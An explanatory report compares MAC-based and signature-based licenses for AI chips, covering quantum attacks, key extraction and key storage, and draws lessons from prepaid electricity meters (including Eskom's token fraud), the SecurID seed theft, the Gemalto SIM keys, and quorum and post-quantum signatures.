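Petrie says an AES circuit takes up 20 square micrometers in an older manufacturing process. This looks like a mistake, because that area holds only a few dozen logic gates and AES needs thousands. But a compact AES circuit with protection against eavesdropping is roughly as big as the ECDSA circuit in his main design, so thousands of blocks should still fit on a chip.

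### Could a quantum computer find the key?

Shor's algorithm recovers an ECDSA private key from a repeating pattern in the point aG + bQ. The attacker can compute that point on his own quantum computer because G and Q are public. To look for a pattern in a MAC, he would need K_i, but he has only old licenses, each of which gives him the tag for one nonce.

Some MACs contain a pattern that a quantum computer could exploit. *Breaking Symmetric Cryptosystems using Quantum Period Finding* (2016) describes how to forge tags for several widely used MACs, including CMAC, with Simon's algorithm, a relative of Shor's. The attack needs only a few hundred queries, but the device that holds the key has to accept inputs in superposition, so it must itself be a quantum computer. According to the European standards body ETSI (2025), a key held only on ordinary devices isn't vulnerable. The AI chip and the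 authority's server are both ordinary devices in this sense.

The remaining attack is to search for the key. An ordinary computer would have to try half the possible keys on average. Grover's algorithm, published in 1996, uses a quantum computer and starts with every key in superposition, all with equal weight. Each step tests all the keys together against a known nonce and tag, and shifts some weight toward the key that fits. For N possible keys, the right one has nearly all the weight after about (π/4)√N steps. With a million keys, that is about 785 steps instead of 500,000 tries.

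For a 256-bit key, the square root is still enormous:

(π/4) × √(2^256) ≈ 2.7 × 10^38 steps

Each step has to run AES on the quantum computer. Sarah D. and Peter C. (2024), of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *On the practical cost of Grover for AES key recovery*, use a circuit that takes 1,025 cycles for AES-256 and assume 200 billionths of a second per cycle. At that speed, a single machine would need about 1.7 × 10^27 years to recover a key.

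Using more machines helps less than it would in an ordinary search. If 10,000 machines divide the keys equally, the search runs only 100 times faster, because the time it takes depends on the square root of the number of keys each machine searches. Sarah D. and Peter C. calculate that an attacker would need 2^179 machines, each with about 4,000 error-free qubits, to finish in about two years. That is thousands of times the number of atoms in the Earth. ETSI's report gives the same figures, but it isn't independent support, because their British paper was drawn from a draft of it.

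A shorter, 128-bit key would probably be enough. Valsorda, in *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*, calculates that finding a 128-bit AES key within ten years would take 140 trillion quantum circuits running in parallel. He puts the total computation at 4.3 × 10^23 times that needed to break a 256-bit elliptic curve with Shor's algorithm. The US standards agency NIST agrees about AES, and its draft transition plan would disallow quantum-vulnerable methods from 2035 but keep every AES key size.

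The contrast with elliptic curves has grown. Google Quantum AI's *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) estimates that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits could break a 256-bit curve in minutes. One version of the calculation needs at most 1,200 logical (error-corrected) qubits. According to *Quantum Horizon* (2026), experimenters have demonstrated about a hundred at most. If someone builds the machine Google describes, a forger could use it to compute an ECDSA license-signing key in minutes, but it would not help them recover an AES key.

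These estimates assume that AES has no hidden flaw. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that an AI model had made the best attack on a shortened form of AES-128 between 200 and 800 times faster. That form has 7 rounds of scrambling, while full AES-128 has 10 and AES-256 has 14. The attack also requires encryptions of 2^105 chosen inputs. A chip owner could get some by sending the authority made-up nonces, but at two licenses a day he would never get near that number.

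Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, argues that AI is unlikely to get much further. Public-key methods need a clean mathematical structure, which an attacker can study, whereas designers of ciphers like AES try to remove all structure. He also predicted that language models wouldn't break any established scheme, which looks doubtful now that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced weaknesses, in December, without disclosing the details. One of these could in principle be in AES, but the advice to replace RSA and elliptic curves, which are public-key methods, fits Aumasson's argument.

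### Extracting a key from a chip

Unlike a chip that checks signatures, a chip that checks MACs contains the secret key needed to forge its own licenses. Its owner could try to extract the key by probing the circuits or by side-channel analysis, which infers a key from the power a chip draws or the radio waves it emits while computing. Each time he submits a false license, the block uses the key to encrypt a nonce he can read, and he can record the power draw. He can repeat this as often as the chip allows.

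If each chip has its own secret key, an attacker who extracts one can forge licenses only for that chip, whereas a key shared by every chip would let him forge licenses for all of them. He also has to extract the key without destroying the chip, which rules out grinding it down layer by layer to read the antifuses.

If each chip has 1,000 security blocks, each with its own key, the smuggling ring with 10,000 chips would need 10 million keys. At one hour per key, a single laboratory would take more than 1,100 years to extract them. But a side-channel method that worked on one block would probably work on the others, and an attacker might automate it or record many blocks at once. To guard against this, Petrie recommends circuits that take the same time and draw the same power whatever the key is.

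For physical attacks, then, separate secret keys are somewhat worse than signatures, though the attacker has to start again with each chip.

### A billion keys or one

The authority needs a copy of every key. For a million chips with 1,000 blocks each:

1,000,000 × 1,000 = 10^9 keys

10^9 keys × 32 bytes = 32 gigabytes

The whole list of keys would fit on a memory card. The authority couldn't lock the list in a vault, because it would need the keys for every renewal. It would also need backups, because if it lost a chip's key, that chip would stop working permanently.

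Petrie wants the authority to keep a signing key inside a hardware security module, but these modules generally can't hold a billion keys. The authority would more likely store an encrypted list of the keys on ordinary disks and use the module to protect the key that decrypts it. A thief would then need either both the list and the decryption key, or control of the machine that uses them.

Another option is not to store the keys at all. The authority could keep one 32-byte master key and derive the rest:

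K_i = MAC(K_master, i)

The factory would load K_i into block i, and the authority would recompute it whenever the block needed a license. Extracting K_4417 from its block wouldn't reveal the master key or any other block's key. But anyone who stole the master key could compute every block's key, because the block numbers aren't secret.

| What a thief takes | Size | What it can license | Could a quantum computer calculate it? |
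|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA license-signing key | 32 bytes | Every chip with the matching verification key | Yes, from the verification key |
| Master key | 32 bytes | Every chip whose keys come from it, including chips not yet made | Not by any known practical method |
| Full list of separate keys | 32 gigabytes | Every chip on the list | Not by any known practical method |
| All the keys from one chip | 32 kilobytes | That chip | Not by any known practical method |

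Stealing the master key would do as much damage as stealing a signing key, and the authority couldn't change the keys in the chips' antifuses. Replacing signatures with MACs therefore wouldn't protect against a spy or a corrupt employee who could copy the master key.

A stored list can limit the damage from a theft. A thief who copied a tenth of the list could license at most a tenth of the blocks, and if each tenth covered different chips, the other chips would be safe. The list also doesn't contain keys for chips not yet made, so next year's chips would be safe if the authority had found and closed the leak.

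The authority could also give each batch of chips its own master key. With batches of 10,000, a million chips would need 100 master keys. This works better than giving each batch its own signing key, because a quantum computer couldn't calculate the master keys one after another. The forger would have to steal each one, which is harder if the authority stores them separately.

### Loading the keys

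A factory can build the same verification key into every chip as part of the circuit pattern, and never needs to see the private key. Secret keys have to differ from block to block, so someone must write them in after the chip is made. For a million chips, a billion secret keys would pass through the factory or the company that tests and packages the chips.

A dishonest technician could copy the keys on the way. To guard against tampering at the factory, Petrie proposes taking apart a sample of finished chips and comparing them with the design. This could reveal an altered circuit but not a copied key, because copying a key doesn't physically change the chip.

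In another design, Petrie specifies programming the antifuses while the chip is still in a trusted facility. AES blocks would need the same precaution. A security module at the facility could derive each key and write it directly into the block, so workers would never handle a list of keys. But the module would then contain a master key, which the authority would have to protect at the factory as well as at its own offices.

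Chips could also generate their own secrets. A physical unclonable function, which Petrie mentions as an option, turns tiny manufacturing differences between circuits into a number that is hard to reproduce. The authority would still have to read enough of each chip's secret to check or make licenses later, so a dishonest technician could copy it then.

### Why rival states would struggle to share control

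With signatures, a chip can check a license without holding the key needed to make one. Two rival states could each build a verification key into a chip, keep the matching private key at home, and have the chip require both signatures. Neither state could find the other's private key by examining the chip.

With MACs, the chip would have to contain a secret key from each state. Suppose the United States and China adopted the mutual veto that Aarne and Petrie suggest. Every chip in China would contain an American key, and Chinese laboratories could spend years trying to extract it. Each extracted key would let China run one more chip without American approval. The United States could do the same with the Chinese keys in its own chips. A state that controlled the factory could copy both sets of keys as they were loaded, so it might not need to extract any.

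One partial solution, which Petrie doesn't discuss, is to divide the security blocks between the two states. Each would load keys into its half, and the chip would work only if both halves had licenses. Neither state would have to show the other its list. But each would need to load its keys without the other watching, and whichever state held the chip could still try to extract the other's keys.

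Two parties can compute a tag together without either learning the whole key, but this takes much more computation and communication than computing an ordinary tag, which would be a burden at thousands of renewals a second. It also protects the key only at the authority's end, since the chip still contains all of it.

Inspections would become harder too. An inspector who finds a signed license on a chip can check it with the public key, and anyone else can repeat the check. To check a tag, he would need K_i, which he could also have used to make the tag. If he accused a government of secretly licensing its own chips, the government could reply that he had forged the evidence.

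### A block that uses no cryptography

Petrie also sketches a block that would still work as intended if someone found a flaw in AES. The factory writes 10,000 random bits into the block's antifuses, and the authority keeps a copy. To request a license, the block generates a nonce that selects 50 positions. The license consists of the 50 bits at those positions, and the block compares them with its own.

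Someone who has never seen a license for the block has to guess all 50 bits, with a 1 in 2^50 (about 1 in 10^15) chance of being right on each try. Petrie adds a one-second delay to generating nonces and checking licenses, so at one try a second, guessing would take 36 million years on average. A faster computer wouldn't help, because only the block can check a guess.

However, each genuine license reveals 50 of the secret bits, and the owner can write them down. Petrie therefore makes these licenses last a month and allows for about 100 over five years. Those 100 licenses would reveal at most 5,000 bits, half the total. A license for a typical new nonce would then need 25 bits the owner knows and 25 he doesn't. That leaves 2^25, or about 34 million, possible combinations, which Petrie calculates would take about a year to try at one a second.

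This estimate treats every nonce as typical. The following calculation is original and doesn't come from Petrie's paper. Suppose the block generates a fresh nonce after every wrong answer. Some nonces will happen to ask for 35 known bits, which leaves only 15 to guess, and these lucky cases greatly improve the attacker's odds. For any one position, he has a 1/2 chance of knowing the bit and otherwise a 1/2 chance of guessing it:

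chance of getting one bit right = 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4

chance of getting all 50 right = (3/4)^50 ≈ 1 in 1.8 million

At one try a second, he would succeed after about 20 days on average, instead of a year.

But 100 licenses wouldn't normally reveal half the bits, because some positions come up more than once. Each license misses a given bit with probability 0.995:

share still secret after 100 licenses = 0.995^100 ≈ 0.61

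The owner therefore knows about 39 percent of the bits. His chance of getting one bit right falls to about 0.70, and of getting all 50 right to about 1 in 68 million. The average time becomes about two years. Petrie's estimate is close to this because one of his two simplifications raises it and the other lowers it.

An owner who planned ahead could restart the block repeatedly and send the authority only the nonces that mostly selected bits he hadn't seen, which would bring the time back down toward 20 days. Frequent restarts would also use up more licenses. After 200 licenses with random positions, he would know 63 percent of the bits, and an average attack would take only seven hours. The authority would have to strictly limit the number of licenses for each block, even if an honest owner's chips kept crashing.

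These are average times to guess one license for one block. An attacker could work on all the blocks at once, but he would have to wait for the one that took longest. On a chip with 1,000 blocks of this type, that would take about 7.5 times the average, or five months instead of 20 days and 16 years instead of two. He would also have to keep the power on throughout, because a restart would erase the licenses he had already guessed.

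The design is easy to strengthen. With 20,000 secret bits and 100 bits per license, an attacker who knew half the bits would succeed with probability (3/4)^100 per try, so a forgery would take about 99,000 years on average at one try a second. However, the design requires a lot of secret data. At 10,000 bits per block, a billion blocks would need 1.25 terabytes, about 40 times as much as the list of AES keys, and the stronger version would need twice that. Deriving the bits from a master key would save the space, but the block would then depend on cryptography again.

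### How public keys could let the forger back in

A MAC protects only the license check. In Petrie's firmware design, that check is part of the firmware, and the chip accepts any firmware with the chip maker's signature. If the authority switched its licenses to MACs but the chip maker kept signing firmware with RSA or ECDSA, a forger with a quantum computer could calculate the firmware-signing key. The forger could then sign firmware that skips the license check, without learning any K_i. If the firmware could read K_i, the forger could also sign a version that outputs it.

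Security blocks avoid the problem as long as their keys stay inside circuits that the firmware can't read or change. ECDSA attestations could still be forged, so the chip could instead tag its usage reports with a second secret key that it shares with the authority.

Delivering the keys could also expose them. If the authority sends K_i to the factory over an internet connection that uses elliptic curves to agree on an encryption key, an eavesdropper could save the traffic now and decrypt it once he has a quantum computer. The full list is only 32 gigabytes, and since nobody can change the keys in the antifuses, his recording would stay useful for as long as the chips did. A signature scheme avoids this weakness because the authority sends the factory only a public key.

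The authority could send the keys by courier, or over a connection protected by ML-KEM, the new US standard for agreeing on encryption keys in a way that resists quantum computers. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the quantum attack Anthropic published on November 30 would need far more than 2^1000 operations even against the weakest version of the standards it targets. The cryptographers who reviewed the attack expect others to improve it, and they advise combining schemes that rely on different mathematics. The authority could also mix the key from ML-KEM with a random secret already delivered to the factory by courier. An eavesdropper would then have to both break ML-KEM and steal the courier's secret to read the keys.

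## How have symmetric-key tokens held up in other industries?

Since the 1990s, prepaid electricity meters have worked much like licensed chips. A household buys a 20-digit number, called a token, and types it into the meter, which adds the purchased electricity to the household's credit. When the credit runs out, the meter cuts off the supply until someone enters another token. A typical meter has no network connection, so it checks each token locally, using a secret key that the electricity company can also compute.

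Most of these meters follow the Standard Transfer Specification (STS), which became the international standard IEC 62055-41 in 2007. *STS Edition 2*, a brochure from the STS Association, which maintains the standard, counted about 50 million meters in 94 countries some years ago. That scale makes STS the best available test of offline usage licenses with secret keys. Its largest known failure, at the South African electricity company Eskom, seems to have come from inside the company rather than from a broken key.

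### A license short enough to type

STS tokens have to be short because people type them in. Twenty digits can hold 66 bits. An ECDSA signature takes up 512 bits, so it would add 155 digits to every purchase, and even a 128-bit tag would add 39. An ordinary credit token uses its 66 bits like this:

| Field | Bits | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Class | 2 | Separates credit from other instructions, such as a change of key |
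| Subclass | 4 | Separates electricity from water and gas |
| Random number | 4 | Makes similar tokens look different |
| Token identifier | 24 | Records the minute of issue |
| Amount | 16 | Sets the credit |
| Checksum | 16 | Reveals errors in the other fields |

The company's vending system computes the checksum and uses the meter's own key to encrypt everything except the class. The meter decrypts the block and computes the checksum again. If a customer changes one digit, the decrypted block is gibberish, and its checksum is almost certainly wrong.

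STS tokens use a scheme similar to a MAC, but anyone can compute the checksum without a secret key. The checksum protects the token only because the vending system encrypts it along with the rest of the token.

The check is also much weaker than a 128-bit tag. A random number passes if it has the right checksum, the right subclass and a recent enough identifier, which happens about once in 1.8 million tries. That may be good enough for a keypad, especially if the meter locks after repeated errors. With the same check, an AI chip that tested 1,000 license files a second would accept a random one after about half an hour.

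Each meter's key comes from a vending key, which is a master key for a group of meters:

meter key = F(vending key, meter number, supply group, tariff, key revision number)

A supply group is usually the customers of one utility or in one area, so it resembles a batch of AI chips with its own master key. The STS Association's key management centers supply vending keys to meter makers in encrypted form, according to the association's *Introduction to the Standard Transfer Specification (STS)*. Vending systems keep their vending keys in secure modules, which make tokens without releasing the key.

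To prevent replay, the meter stores at least the last 50 identifiers it has accepted. It rejects a token whose identifier is on the list or is older than everything on it. Petrie's firmware design stores only the highest license number, which is simpler, but if a customer bought two tokens and entered the newer one first, the older one would be rejected.

The amount field can hold up to about 1.8 million kilowatt-hours, enough to supply a household that uses 300 a month for 500 years. Someone who could make tokens would need only one per meter, unless the meter rejected such a large amount.

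### The identifiers run out

STS identifiers counted minutes from January 1, 1993, in a 24-bit number. That number can count 16,777,216 minutes, or almost 32 years, so the identifiers ran out on November 24, 2024. The count then had to restart from a later date, and meters would have rejected new tokens as older than the ones in their memory.

Clearing the memory would have solved this, but it would also have let customers reuse their old tokens, so the utilities also had to change each meter's key to stop those tokens from decrypting. Customers could do this themselves by typing in two extra 20-digit codes, which together cleared the memory and delivered the new key. The codes came with token purchases, so staff had to visit many of the households that never bought tokens.

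Eskom's *Annual Financial Statements 2025* (2025) reports that the company recoded 7.2 million meters, which also helped it find about 2.2 million "zero buyers", prepaid customers who were buying no electricity. Some of their homes may have been empty, but others were getting electricity without paying. These customers resemble a chip owner who has forged licenses and stops contacting the authority. Eskom found many of them only because it had to reach every meter.

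The key change also made stockpiled tokens useless once the customer recoded the meter. An AI licensing authority could cancel spare licenses the same way if its chips' keys could be changed, but the antifuse keys in Petrie's design can't be.

However, recoding wouldn't reliably shut out someone who had stolen a vending key. The codes contain the new meter key, encrypted with the old one. A thief with the old vending key could compute the old meter key and use it to decrypt the new one, and a customer who wanted illegal tokens would willingly show him the codes.

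### What Edition 2 changes

The STS Association's second edition addresses attacks on the keys. Older meters have 64-bit keys, which are short by modern standards. Edition 2 adds MISTY1, a cipher with 128-bit keys, and withdraws some older algorithms. It also introduces a method of deriving meter keys with a standard MAC, as in the master-key scheme for AI chips. Longer keys need more codes, and SASO's *Electricity Metering* (2019), a draft Saudi version of the standard, has separate sets of key-change tokens for 64-bit and 128-bit keys.

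Edition 2 also allows keys to be revoked or to expire. Each token contains its minute of issue, so a meter without a clock can enforce a key's expiry date by rejecting any token issued after it. This limits what an unauthorized user can do with an unmodified vending machine, which dates its tokens correctly. Someone with the key itself could backdate a token, as long as its identifier wasn't too old for the meter's memory.

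The brochure promises compatibility with existing systems, so utilities can keep old meters in service alongside new ones. A household therefore gets the improvements only when its meter can use them and the utility changes its key.

### Illegal tokens at Eskom

State-owned Eskom disclosed the breach on December 19, 2024, in its results for the year to March 2024. A forensic investigation had found illegal tokens generated in bulk on the company's online vending system, according to *Loss before tax for the 2024 financial year improves by R9 billion* (2024). Eskom thought this was unlikely without collusion between staff and outsiders.

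Some of the tokens were for meters with the old keys and some for meters that had already received new ones, so the change of keys hadn't shut the perpetrators out. One would expect this if they were using the vending system, which needed the new keys to serve honest customers.

South Africa's Auditor-General gave members of parliament more details in January 2025. According to *Eskom’s massive prepaid blunder* (BusinessTech, 2025), the forensic investigation had identified unauthorized use of "privileged-level access" to create working tokens. *Hikes alone won’t guarantee Eskom’s viability, warns AGSA* (Creamer, 2025) reported that Eskom employees with this access had created tokens on a large scale.

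The public evidence therefore points to misuse of the issuing system. None of these accounts mentions a broken cipher or a key extracted from a meter. TechCentral reported that Eskom's chief executive, Dan Marokane, said the scheme involved hacking internal IT systems, but attackers can hack a vending system without breaking its keys. Eskom hasn't published the forensic report, so someone may also have copied a vending key.

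The role of older equipment is also unclear. BusinessTech's *Major corruption scandal hits Eskom* says the scheme also used outdated credit dispensing units, machines that could make tokens without contacting a central server. Eskom introduced the online system in 2008, according to MyBroadband's *Eskom prepaid electricity system breached*, and has discontinued the offline one. A stolen offline machine could keep issuing tokens for as long as its keys remained valid. Central control should have prevented that, but it also meant dishonest insiders could issue tokens for millions of meters from one system.

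An ordinary STS meter can't consult a database, so it can't distinguish a token made by a dishonest employee from any other. According to Eskom's 2025 accounts, a meter accepts an illicit token and adds the credit. BusinessTech's report on the January briefing instead describes meters checking tokens against Eskom's database. If all meters did so, an illegal token would work only if it were in the database.

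### How much did Eskom lose?

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the illegal tokens alone. Eskom put its lost revenue from electricity theft at about R23 billion (roughly $1.3 billion at the time) in the year to March 2024. News reports often mention this number alongside the breach, but it also covers illegal connections and meters that customers bypassed or tampered with.

Eskom's accounts for the following year value the stolen electricity at R7.07 billion. This is less than the R23 billion customers would have paid, mainly because it counts what Eskom spent on coal, water and environmental levies to generate the electricity. For the year to March 2026, McLeod (2026), in *The R45-billion missing from Eskom's income statement*, puts the theft at 13.1 billion kilowatt-hours and R29 billion in unbilled revenue, or R2.21 per kilowatt-hour. Mawson (2026), in *Eskom’s R30bn profit can’t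 outrun R6bn electricity theft*, puts Eskom's cost at R6.6 billion, or about R0.50 per kilowatt-hour.

Eskom can estimate total theft by taking the electricity it sends out and subtracting what it sold and what the wires and transformers should have lost. It attributes the rest mostly to theft. This method doesn't distinguish theft using illegal tokens from theft using cables that bypass the meter.

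Records of token creation could have distinguished the two, but the Auditor-General found that logs were missing and backups inadequate. Only inspecting meters by hand could show whether outsiders had used the tokens. The auditors also criticized weak access controls and said Eskom's staff had a limited understanding of the prepaid system.

Eskom's statements also differ on whose meters the tokens fit. In September 2025, Eskom (2025) said its tokens couldn't work on municipal meters because municipalities ran independent vending systems. In accounts that its board approved eleven days later, it said the breach had produced tokens for Eskom and for municipalities that used its vending platform. Both statements could be true of different municipalities, but the first leaves out those that used Eskom's platform. If the accounts are right, separate supply groups did little to contain the breach,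 because one system could issue tokens for several of them.

### Where the case stands in 2026

In July 2025, Eskom (2025) acknowledged weaknesses in the vending system's physical security and cybersecurity, and said it had suspended the employees implicated so far. Mawson, in *Eskom makes gains in containing electricity breach*, reported an internal inquiry into 22 employees who may have benefited. By September the company had dismissed some staff, tightened access to the system and introduced weekly reports that flag irregularities.

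On January 7, 2026, Eskom (2026) reported no new breaches and said vending fraud was down to "very low levels". The police investigation was continuing, and Eskom was still working to replace the vending system. The claim about fraud levels is Eskom's own, and it doesn't show how many of the earlier tokens are still unused.

That was still unknown in September 2026. According to Mawson, Eskom expects the illegal tokens to keep adding to its losses but can't say how many exist or how many of them customers have already used. Smart meters can help because they report consumption, which lets Eskom detect illegal tokens. The company planned to install 800,000 of these meters in the year to March 2026 but fell 24 percent short. It had earlier blamed delays on intimidation, violence and work stoppages.

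### The SecurID seeds

A secret key can also leak from the company that made the device. RSA Security sold small SecurID devices for logging in to computer networks. Every minute, each device displayed a new code computed from the time and a secret number called a seed. The customer's login server had a copy of the seed and computed the same code.

RSA kept copies of customers' seeds too. In March 2011 it announced that intruders had stolen information about SecurID. They had got in by emailing employees an infected spreadsheet. RSA initially said the information wouldn't enable a successful direct attack on its customers. In June it confirmed that attackers had used the stolen information to try to break into Lockheed Martin, an American arms maker, which said it had stopped them.

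RSA offered to replace many customers' devices, and its parent company set aside $66 million for the response. Ten years later, former employees told *Wired* that the intruders had copied the seeds. An attacker with a seed usually still needed the user's PIN and had to work out which user had the matching device. Forging AI chip licenses would be easier, because the chip's owner would be the forger's customer and would provide the device ID.

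RSA could at least mail out new devices. If an AI chip stored its secret keys in antifuses, the equivalent would be replacing the chip, which cost $25,000 in the earlier example.

### The SIM card keys

Keys are also vulnerable while one organization sends them to another. A SIM card shares a secret key with the phone company. The network sends the phone a random number, and the card uses the key to compute the right reply, much as an authority answers a security block's nonce. The card and the network also use the secret key to derive another key that encrypts calls over the air.

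According to documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published by *The Intercept* in February 2015, British and American intelligence agencies had penetrated the internal networks of Gemalto, a Dutch company that made about two billion SIM cards a year. They had also searched the communications of people at SIM makers and phone companies for files of keys being sent to the phone companies. Anyone with a phone's key could decrypt its intercepted calls without the phone company's help.

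Gemalto replied within a week. It said the two agencies had probably run an operation against it in 2010 and 2011, but that the operation had reached only its office networks and couldn't have led to a massive theft of keys. By 2010 it was sending keys to most customers through a secure system, and it said stolen keys would have exposed calls only on older, second-generation networks. It also said it had never supplied the Somali phone company from which the agencies had reportedly taken 300,000 keys.

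That last point suggests that some of the keys came from other suppliers, but it doesn't rule out that some came from Gemalto. Several security experts doubted that the company could rule out a large theft after investigating for a few days, since the intrusions were about five years old. The number of Gemalto keys the agencies obtained remains unknown, but an authority that sent secret keys to an AI chip factory would be exposed to the method of theft described in the documents.

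### How far does the comparison with AI chips go?

A licensing system for AI chips would have almost the same insider problem as Eskom, whether it used MACs or signatures, and a dishonest official could expect larger bribes. A smuggling ring with $250 million worth of chips could offer a bribe of $2.5 million and add only 1 percent to its costs.

Missing logs like Eskom's would be just as damaging to chip licensing. An authority that compares the licenses a chip has used with those it has issued needs a complete record of the licenses it issued. If insiders can issue licenses without leaving a record, or erase the record afterward, an honest chip's report of those licenses may look like an error. If they can add false entries, a forged license will look genuine.

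The record of STS is weaker evidence about whether owners could extract keys from their devices. Breaking into a meter's circuits yields free electricity for one home, and a thief can get that more easily by running a cable around the meter. If an AI chip rents for $2 an hour, a month of use is worth about $1,460, many times a household's electricity bill, and bypassing the license check could require work on microscopic circuits. The chip's owner might also be a state with its own laboratories, a kind of attacker that the fifty million STS meters in ordinary homes have never faced on a large scale.

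AI chips also don't need the compromise that put secret keys in meters. A data center can load a 512-bit signature as easily as a 20-digit number, so an AI licensing scheme can keep every key that could forge a license out of the devices. Unlike STS, such a scheme would need protection against quantum computers.

Eskom also has the advantage of supplying the electricity that an illegal token releases, so the theft shows up in its energy balance even when it can't find the thief. A licensing authority supplies only permission, so it can't detect forged licenses this way unless it has reliable figures from another source on how much the chips are running.

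AI chips would be much easier to inspect than Eskom's meters. Eskom would have to visit millions of homes, some in places where its installation teams have met violence. If 7.2 million AI chips were in data centers of 10,000 chips each, inspectors would have 720 sites to visit. They could inspect only the sites they know about and are allowed to enter.

The authority would need that advantage because it could tolerate much less cheating than Eskom can. In the year to March 2025, Eskom lost about 7.5 percent of its electricity to theft of all kinds and still made its first profit since 2017. If the same share of a million AI chips ran without permission, that would be 75,000 chips, more than seven times the number that Petrie's designs are meant to stop.

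## Can forgery be prevented or repaired by changing the signatures?

A licensing authority could design its signatures to require approval from a second organization. If prepaid electricity tokens had needed such approval, the insiders at Eskom would have needed accomplices in that organization too. The authority could also give different chips different keys, or switch to signatures that a quantum computer can't forge. The measures that work best against a thief do little against someone who can compute a private key, and vice versa.

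### Several signers for each license

In quorum signing, several parties must cooperate to sign a license. Petrie suggests that every regulator involved might have to sign, or a fraction such as two-thirds. Suppose there are three regulators, any two can license a chip, and a thief has a 10 percent chance of obtaining each regulator's key during the chips' working life. If the thefts are independent, his chance of obtaining at least two keys is:

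3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If each of three regulators' keys has an independent 10 percent chance of being compromised, requiring signatures from any two regulators lowers the chance of forgery from 10 percent to 2.8 percent. Requiring all three signatures would lower it to 0.1 percent, but then any regulator that lost its key or refused to sign would stop every chip.

The regulators also have to check requests separately. If two of their servers signed whatever the third one forwarded, a dishonest employee would need access only to the third. A data center with 10,000 chips could need 20 million signatures a day for its security blocks, too many for officials to review one by one, so each regulator's server would have to compare every request with its own list of approved chips.

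Each regulator could have its own key, and the chip would check several signatures. Or the regulators could split a single private key into shares and sign with those, which cryptographers call threshold signing. Suppose the private key is 7. The regulators choose a line with height 7 at position 0, such as 7 + 4x, and each takes one point on it: 11 at position 1, 15 at position 2 and 19 at position 3. Any two points determine the line, and so the key. One point reveals nothing about the key, because a line can be drawn through that point and any height at position 0. Real schemes use remainders and much larger numbers, and the regulators can sign with their shares without putting the key back together. The chip needs only one verification key and checks one ordinary signature.

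Threshold signing, which splits a private key d into shares, gives no protection against a forger who can compute private keys. The chip contains the public key Q = dG, and Shor's algorithm recovers d from Q however many people hold shares. Giving each regulator a separate key helps only slightly. If a quantum computer takes three days per key, requiring two regulators to sign raises the forger's time from three days to six. With nine regulators and a two-thirds rule, the forger would need six keys and 18 days. The same rule would force a thief to break into six organizations to steal the keys.

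### Separate keys for batches of chips

If the authority divides a million chips into 100 batches with separate license-signing keys, a thief who steals one key can forge licenses for 10,000 chips. Petrie's designs are supposed to prevent unauthorized use of that many chips, so the batches would ideally be smaller. The thief would have trouble using the whole batch, though, because honest owners would hold most of it. Smugglers would pay extra for chips from a batch whose key had leaked, and the authority could watch for that.

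Small batches with different verification keys are awkward to manufacture if the key is in mask ROM. A factory prints each layer of a chip through a stencil called a photomask, so a new key requires at least one new mask. The H100 nearly fills the largest area that a mask can print, so a second chip with a different key can't fit on the same mask. The factory could instead write the key into antifuses after printing. Petrie prefers to hardwire the key, because someone could write the wrong one into the antifuses by accident or on purpose.

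Batch keys reduce the damage from a computed key by the same proportion as from a stolen one, but a forger who can compute one key can then compute the rest.

### Signatures that resist quantum computers

Changing the type of signature is the only one of these measures that addresses Shor's algorithm directly. The main candidates are ML-DSA, which relies on lattice problems, and two methods called LMS and SLH-DSA, which rely only on hash functions. NIST has published standards for all three. None of them makes keys harder to steal, and a stolen ML-DSA key can sign licenses just as a stolen ECDSA key can.

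ML-DSA hides its private key behind small errors. The following toy version uses single numbers and keeps only remainders after division by 101. The private key is s = 2, with a small error e = 1. The public key consists of A = 37 and t = 37 × 2 + 1 = 75. To sign a license, the authority takes three steps:

1. It picks a random number, y = 10, and computes 37 × 10 = 370, which leaves a remainder of 67.
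2. It keeps only the tens digit, 6, and hashes it together with the license to get a number c. Suppose c = 3.
3. It computes z = y + cs = 10 + 3 × 2 = 16 and sends c and z as the signature.

The chip computes Az − ct = 37 × 16 − 3 × 75 = 367, which leaves a remainder of 64. The error has changed 67 to 64, but the tens digit is still 6, so the chip gets the same hash and accepts the license. The chip also checks that z is small, because otherwise a forger could find a suitable z by ordinary algebra.

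The real method replaces these numbers with groups of polynomials that have 256 coefficients each. Recovering s would be easy if t were exactly As, but nobody has found a practical way to do it once the error is added, even with a quantum computer. The authority must also discard any attempt in which z is too large, because publishing it could reveal information about s.

LMS uses hashes instead of lattices. In the simplest scheme it builds on, the signer chooses two secret numbers for each bit of the message and publishes their hashes. The signer then reveals the first number of each pair if the bit is 0, or the second if it is 1. Anyone can hash the revealed numbers and compare the results with the published hashes, but a forger would have to work out an unrevealed number from its hash. Each pair can be used for only one signature. LMS shortens these one-time keys and joins up to 2^25 of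 them (about 33.5 million) in a tree of hashes, so that one short hash at the top is the verification key for all of them.

The authority must never use a one-time key twice, because two signatures with the same key can give a forger enough material to make a third. It therefore needs a reliable record of the keys it has used. A server restored from an old backup might reuse keys, much as Sony reused k. For this reason, NIST's rules for LMS forbid copying the private key out of the security module that created it. This rule conflicts with Petrie's advice to keep encrypted backups of the license-signing key in several places, though the authority could divide the one-time keys between several modules from the start.

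SLH-DSA combines one-time keys with keys that can sign a few times. It chooses among so many that it doesn't need to record which ones it has used, but this makes its signatures larger. According to NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page, the agency published a draft in April 2026 with more versions of SLH-DSA for keys that sign a limited number of times.

### What the larger signatures cost

Regenscheid (2026), of NIST, gives 1,312 bytes for the verification key of ML-DSA-44, the smallest version, and 2,420 bytes for its signature. The following table shows how much data a chip with 10,000 security blocks would receive at each renewal:

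| Signature method | Verification key | One signature | Signatures for 10,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA, 256-bit | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | 0.64 MB |
| LMS with 2^25 one-time keys | 48 bytes | 1,260 bytes | 12.6 MB |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | 24 MB |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes | 33 MB |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | 46 MB |
| SLH-DSA, smallest signature | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | 79 MB |

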